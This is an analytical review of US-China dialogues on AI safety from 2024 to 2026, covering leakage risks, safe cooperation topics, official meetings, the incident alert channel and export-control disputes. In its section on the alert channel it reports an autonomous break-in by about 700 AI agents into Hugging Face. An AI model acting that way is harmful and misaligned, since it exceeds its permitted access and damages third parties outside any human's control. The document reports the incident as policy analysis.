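Participants expect spying. The former official in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to convey information and an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials believe AI safety talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see this as a reason to send people who know little.

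*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) divides leakage into two kinds. Experts may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or they may reveal how capable their country's systems already are. The second can happen by accident, such as when someone mentions which research a company is funding, or deliberately, when a participant shares a secret to build trust. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as fragile AI in a power grid, could target it.

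Guest and Williams left out espionage against participants, such as hacking a laptop, and invited others to study it. No AI dialogue is publicly known to have leaked anything important, but a successful theft would probably stay secret. The brief's advice about personal cybersecurity is easy enough to be worth following anyway.

### Which safety topics would help a rival

Choosing topics carefully can reduce the first kind of leakage, and it is on this question that researchers have most developed the brief's warning that help with safety may become help with capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper with 22 co-authors, warns that joint work could advance AI capabilities globally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared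 software. It then rates four areas of work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
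| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It does well because it only has to confirm known facts. Inspectors might still see how a data center protects itself, and one side might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. The proposed remedy for faked compliance is to develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common standard for reporting AI incidents, do best because they record what both sides already know, though states sometimes bend standards to suit their own industries.

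Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability tries to draw out the most a model can do, and the techniques for that also improve performance. Telling models to "think step by step" was once such a technique. This risk affects the brief's proposals, which centered on testing. A shared testing standard looks fairly safe on these ratings, but jointly testing each other's systems does not.

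RAND is more cautious and would rather avoid technical cooperation altogether. Its January 2025 commentary notes that training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both easier to control and more useful. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Even a pure safety gain could backfire, because better safeguards may encourage a country to take more risks. American officials withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that the locks would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

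The seatbelt argument, though, applies to anything that makes AI safer to use, including a good incident-reporting system, and RAND concedes that it partly applies to nontechnical topics too. The main advantage of those topics is that discussing them doesn't give away technical details. American officials might also learn from how incident reporting has worked in China, where AI regulations already require it.

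In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examine where the two countries already agree. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and a few other bodies, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion. Overlap was strong on the reliability of AI systems, openness toward users, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a wide range of interested groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model evaluations, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

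Similar words can still refer to different concerns. One Chinese safety test put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography, while American documents addressed whether AI makes chemical weapons easier to build. The American side of the comparison also relied heavily on a Biden executive order that President Trump has since rescinded.

Agreement on reliability is strong, but reliability is also a clear case of Imbrie and Kania's trade-off. Siddiqui and colleagues would limit talks on technical standards to commercial product safety and leave out national security. They suggest that Track 2 dialogues compare experience with rules such as model registration.

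All these works favor talks about protocols or governance practices, and RAND differs from the others mainly on technical research. But the people behind them overlap. Siddiqui co-led both 2025 studies and works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and two RAND researchers helped write the study of technical cooperation. The ratings are reasoned judgments that nobody has checked against actual exchanges, and nobody has measured how much a dialogue adds to the knowledge that already passes between the two countries. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, so a few days of Track 2 talks probably add little to published science, though this reasoning doesn't apply to unpublished methods from the leading companies.

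The safest topics may not be the most valuable. Kimmel polled former officials and dialogue participants, who ranked AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons near the top for value and feasibility combined. Joint tests for those dangers would require some of the most sensitive knowledge either country has. A shared procedure for reporting incidents would expose far less, but neither side would learn from it whether the other's models can help build a weapon.

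## Evidence from the official talks of 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They reached no agreement, though six months later the two presidents made a short statement about nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed until 2026, when the Trump administration revived them with a different agenda.

### Geneva, May 2024

Two policy officials led the American team: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than its arms control department. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States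 to lift its export controls, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch and add that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The official statements after the talks fit this account. American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions and pressure in the field of AI.

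Asia Society puts more of the blame on institutions. It argues that the Geneva channel did not survive the 2025 change of administration mainly because the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran it lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. It also says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Americans sent technical experts. Both accounts could be partly true if Chhabra and Center brought specialists who knew the subject but had no say over how companies test or release their models.

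The brief's advice to choose the right participants looks sensible on either account, but following it may not have been enough to make the Geneva meeting succeed. If China mainly wanted to discuss export controls, diplomats were a reasonable choice, and Chinese engineers would have had the same instructions. Neither government can choose the other's delegation. Both can try to settle the agenda beforehand, but they apparently had not settled it before Geneva.

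### The nuclear statement of November 2024

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

This is the clearest test of the advice to start small. The statement was one sentence long, covered one use of AI, and required no inspections or concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Both authors see this as a model for later understandings. But it is also a reason not to expect much from such understandings, since they record what the two governments would have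 done anyway.

The leaders did not define "human control" either. An officer with three minutes to approve a strike recommended by a machine is formally in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to aisafetychina's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun therefore wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and ways of assessing risk, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

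No such follow-up is known. Sources also disagree about whether the Geneva dialogue led to the statement. aisafetychina credits the dialogue with producing it, Singer thinks the dialogue failed to deliver meaningful progress, and participants in unofficial talks claim some of the credit. Starting small did produce an agreement, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have led to larger ones, because President Biden left office two months later.

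### A new agenda in 2026

Imbrie and Kania had worried mainly about drones, warning systems and other military equipment, but the talks resumed because of a commercial product. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Criminals with such a model could attack banks or power companies in either country.

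President Trump met Xi in Beijing from May 13 to 15, and they agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off."

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to happen. In early September, Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI. Xiao, who also takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, criticized Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. He also criticized Beijing for not publicly setting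 out an agenda, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

The two governments have given rather different accounts of the meetings since then.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Talks will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The presidents agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue; no details of its scope |
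| New York, September 20 | The dialogue now exists, and the United States has proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security | The two teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange "by November," and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue," with the next exchange "in November," and a channel for incidents |
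| Shenzhen, November 19 | The presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control |

The two governments' accounts of the September summit, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares, match more closely than those of the other talks, though they use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI." The difference is probably harmless, but the brief's first step was a list of shared definitions, and the two sides did not settle on the same word.

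### The incident alert channel

In September the two governments also agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The agreement came sooner than some supporters of the talks expected. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had judged it unrealistic to expect a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines in the next phase. They favored a technical exchange on a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. At most, they thought the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

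The governments announced something closer to that promise than to a crisis mechanism. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private. Outside proposals such as the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would fill these gaps, but neither government is known to have adopted one.

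An incident from July 2026 shows why the threshold matters. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the break-in as an autonomous hack. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The victim was a private platform and no government was responsible, so officials could argue either way about whether such a case threatens national security. If the rule covers it, the American government would have to tell Beijing about a failure at a leading American company, perhaps before anyone understood the cause.

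As with Open Skies, equal duties may burden one country more than the other. The country with the more capable models may have more to report, and its reports could reveal what those models can do.

Chinese and American supporters of the channel have more modest expectations for it than the comparison with a Cold War hotline suggests. Xiao proposed starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and setting up something more formal later. Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel would not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. The brief makes a similar case for talks between rivals. But earlier hotlines often went unanswered, so an agreement to set up a line is weak evidence that either side will use it.

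### Who runs the talks

Trade negotiators have led the revived talks. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report on a day of economic talks, mentions AI only in its last sentence.

Unlike the Geneva delegations, Bessent and He have the authority to commit their governments on economic matters and a direct line to the two presidents. But they can't evaluate frontier models, and the officials who understand the models have little power. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap." The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Bessent has a small staff to coordinate many agencies.

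Most of the American government's expertise in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024, but in a Top Secret setting, so its staff could share little with Chinese counterparts. The Chinese government also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

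This explanation fits later events fairly well. The governments agreed on a channel in September without first reforming their agencies, so weak institutions do not prevent agreement between leaders. But Asia Society had warned that leaders' support without capable agencies produces "a channel rather than a process," and a channel with no known staff or threshold fits that description. The explanation does not easily account for the timing, since American agencies were hardly better organized in September than in May. The Hugging Face incident and the upcoming state visit are more likely reasons for the progress.

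MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each side pair a senior official with technical experts. Singer also wants the American government to work closely with the companies that build frontier models, while allowing for their commercial interests, because they know the products best and can say which details would give away secrets. Under Singer's proposal, the two sides could compare how they organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release, but would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data. There is no public sign yet that either government has included technical experts in the revived talks, so the 2026 meetings have not really tested this part of the brief's advice.

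### Chips, copying and safety

American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing has wanted them on the agenda since Geneva. In a possible "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject this in 2026 as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the safety talks altogether, but they also think Washington should not use the talks to slow down Chinese AI or to press China to give up open-source models.

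There are good practical reasons not to trade chips for safety promises. A country can keep using the chips after it abandons its promise, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has done so. The trade would also give China a reason to withhold precautions that it might otherwise take for its own sake.

Chinese commentators object that excluding chips from the talks lets the United States choose the subjects. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom aisafetychina quotes, wants reciprocal exchanges on subjects such as incident reports and testing methods, but she warns that China would not accept a passive role under rules that the United States alone had defined. Bessent also asks for "balance and reciprocity," though he was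 referring to the whole relationship, including trade. So both governments can insist on reciprocity, as Imbrie and Kania advised, and still disagree about what a fair exchange would include.

Relations over technology got worse as the talks progressed. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions that summer. On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

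Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The American government ignored this advice twice, and both meetings went ahead. That is some evidence that leaders can keep safety talks separate from the chip dispute when they want a successful summit. Technical exchanges may be more fragile, because they depend on officials and researchers who have to show they are not helping a rival.

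### Shenzhen and military decisions

On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. If both governments hold to it, the agreement would be the largest addition to the 2024 statement, because it would cover all military force rather than only nuclear weapons.

But the Chinese government does not appear to have confirmed it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wants AI always to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words at a Shanghai conference in July and at the White House in September, so the wording is not evidence of a new agreement. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement on human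 control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the interview he first spoke of "any military decisions," then of "major military actions," and later of launching a "major military operation." A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the other two. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring "control," the word used in 2024. Until the governments publish a text, Bessent's statement is better read as an American description of a conversation than as a shared rule.

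It is also unclear whether the formal round due in November took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the Americans expected to compare ways of testing models before release. The governments may therefore have counted Shenzhen as the November round. But Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the presidents met, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

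### Multilateral forums and human rights

The brief recommended multilateral forums for times when bilateral talks stall. The United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Declarations on military AI, the brief's main subject, received less support from the two countries. Both endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023, but China did not join that year's American-led declaration on military AI or endorse the more detailed document from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Neither country signed at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

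These forums did little to replace the bilateral talks during the two-year gap, partly because American policy had changed. President Trump opposes new limits on AI, and his administration has asked the G20 not to govern it. After the September summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Meanwhile, China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao notes that some in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. For now, the bilateral talks are the easier route, the reverse of what the brief assumed.

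On surveillance in Xinjiang, the official talks have not followed the brief's advice to raise hard issues openly. The American complaint in Geneva about China's misuse of AI may have covered surveillance, but this is unclear from the public statement. China raised a hard issue of its own there, export controls, and the meeting stalled. The two sides made more progress in 2026 while leaving several of the hardest subjects for later, and neither is known to have raised human rights in that year's AI talks. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that future meetings could take up distillation and AI weapons once there was more trust.
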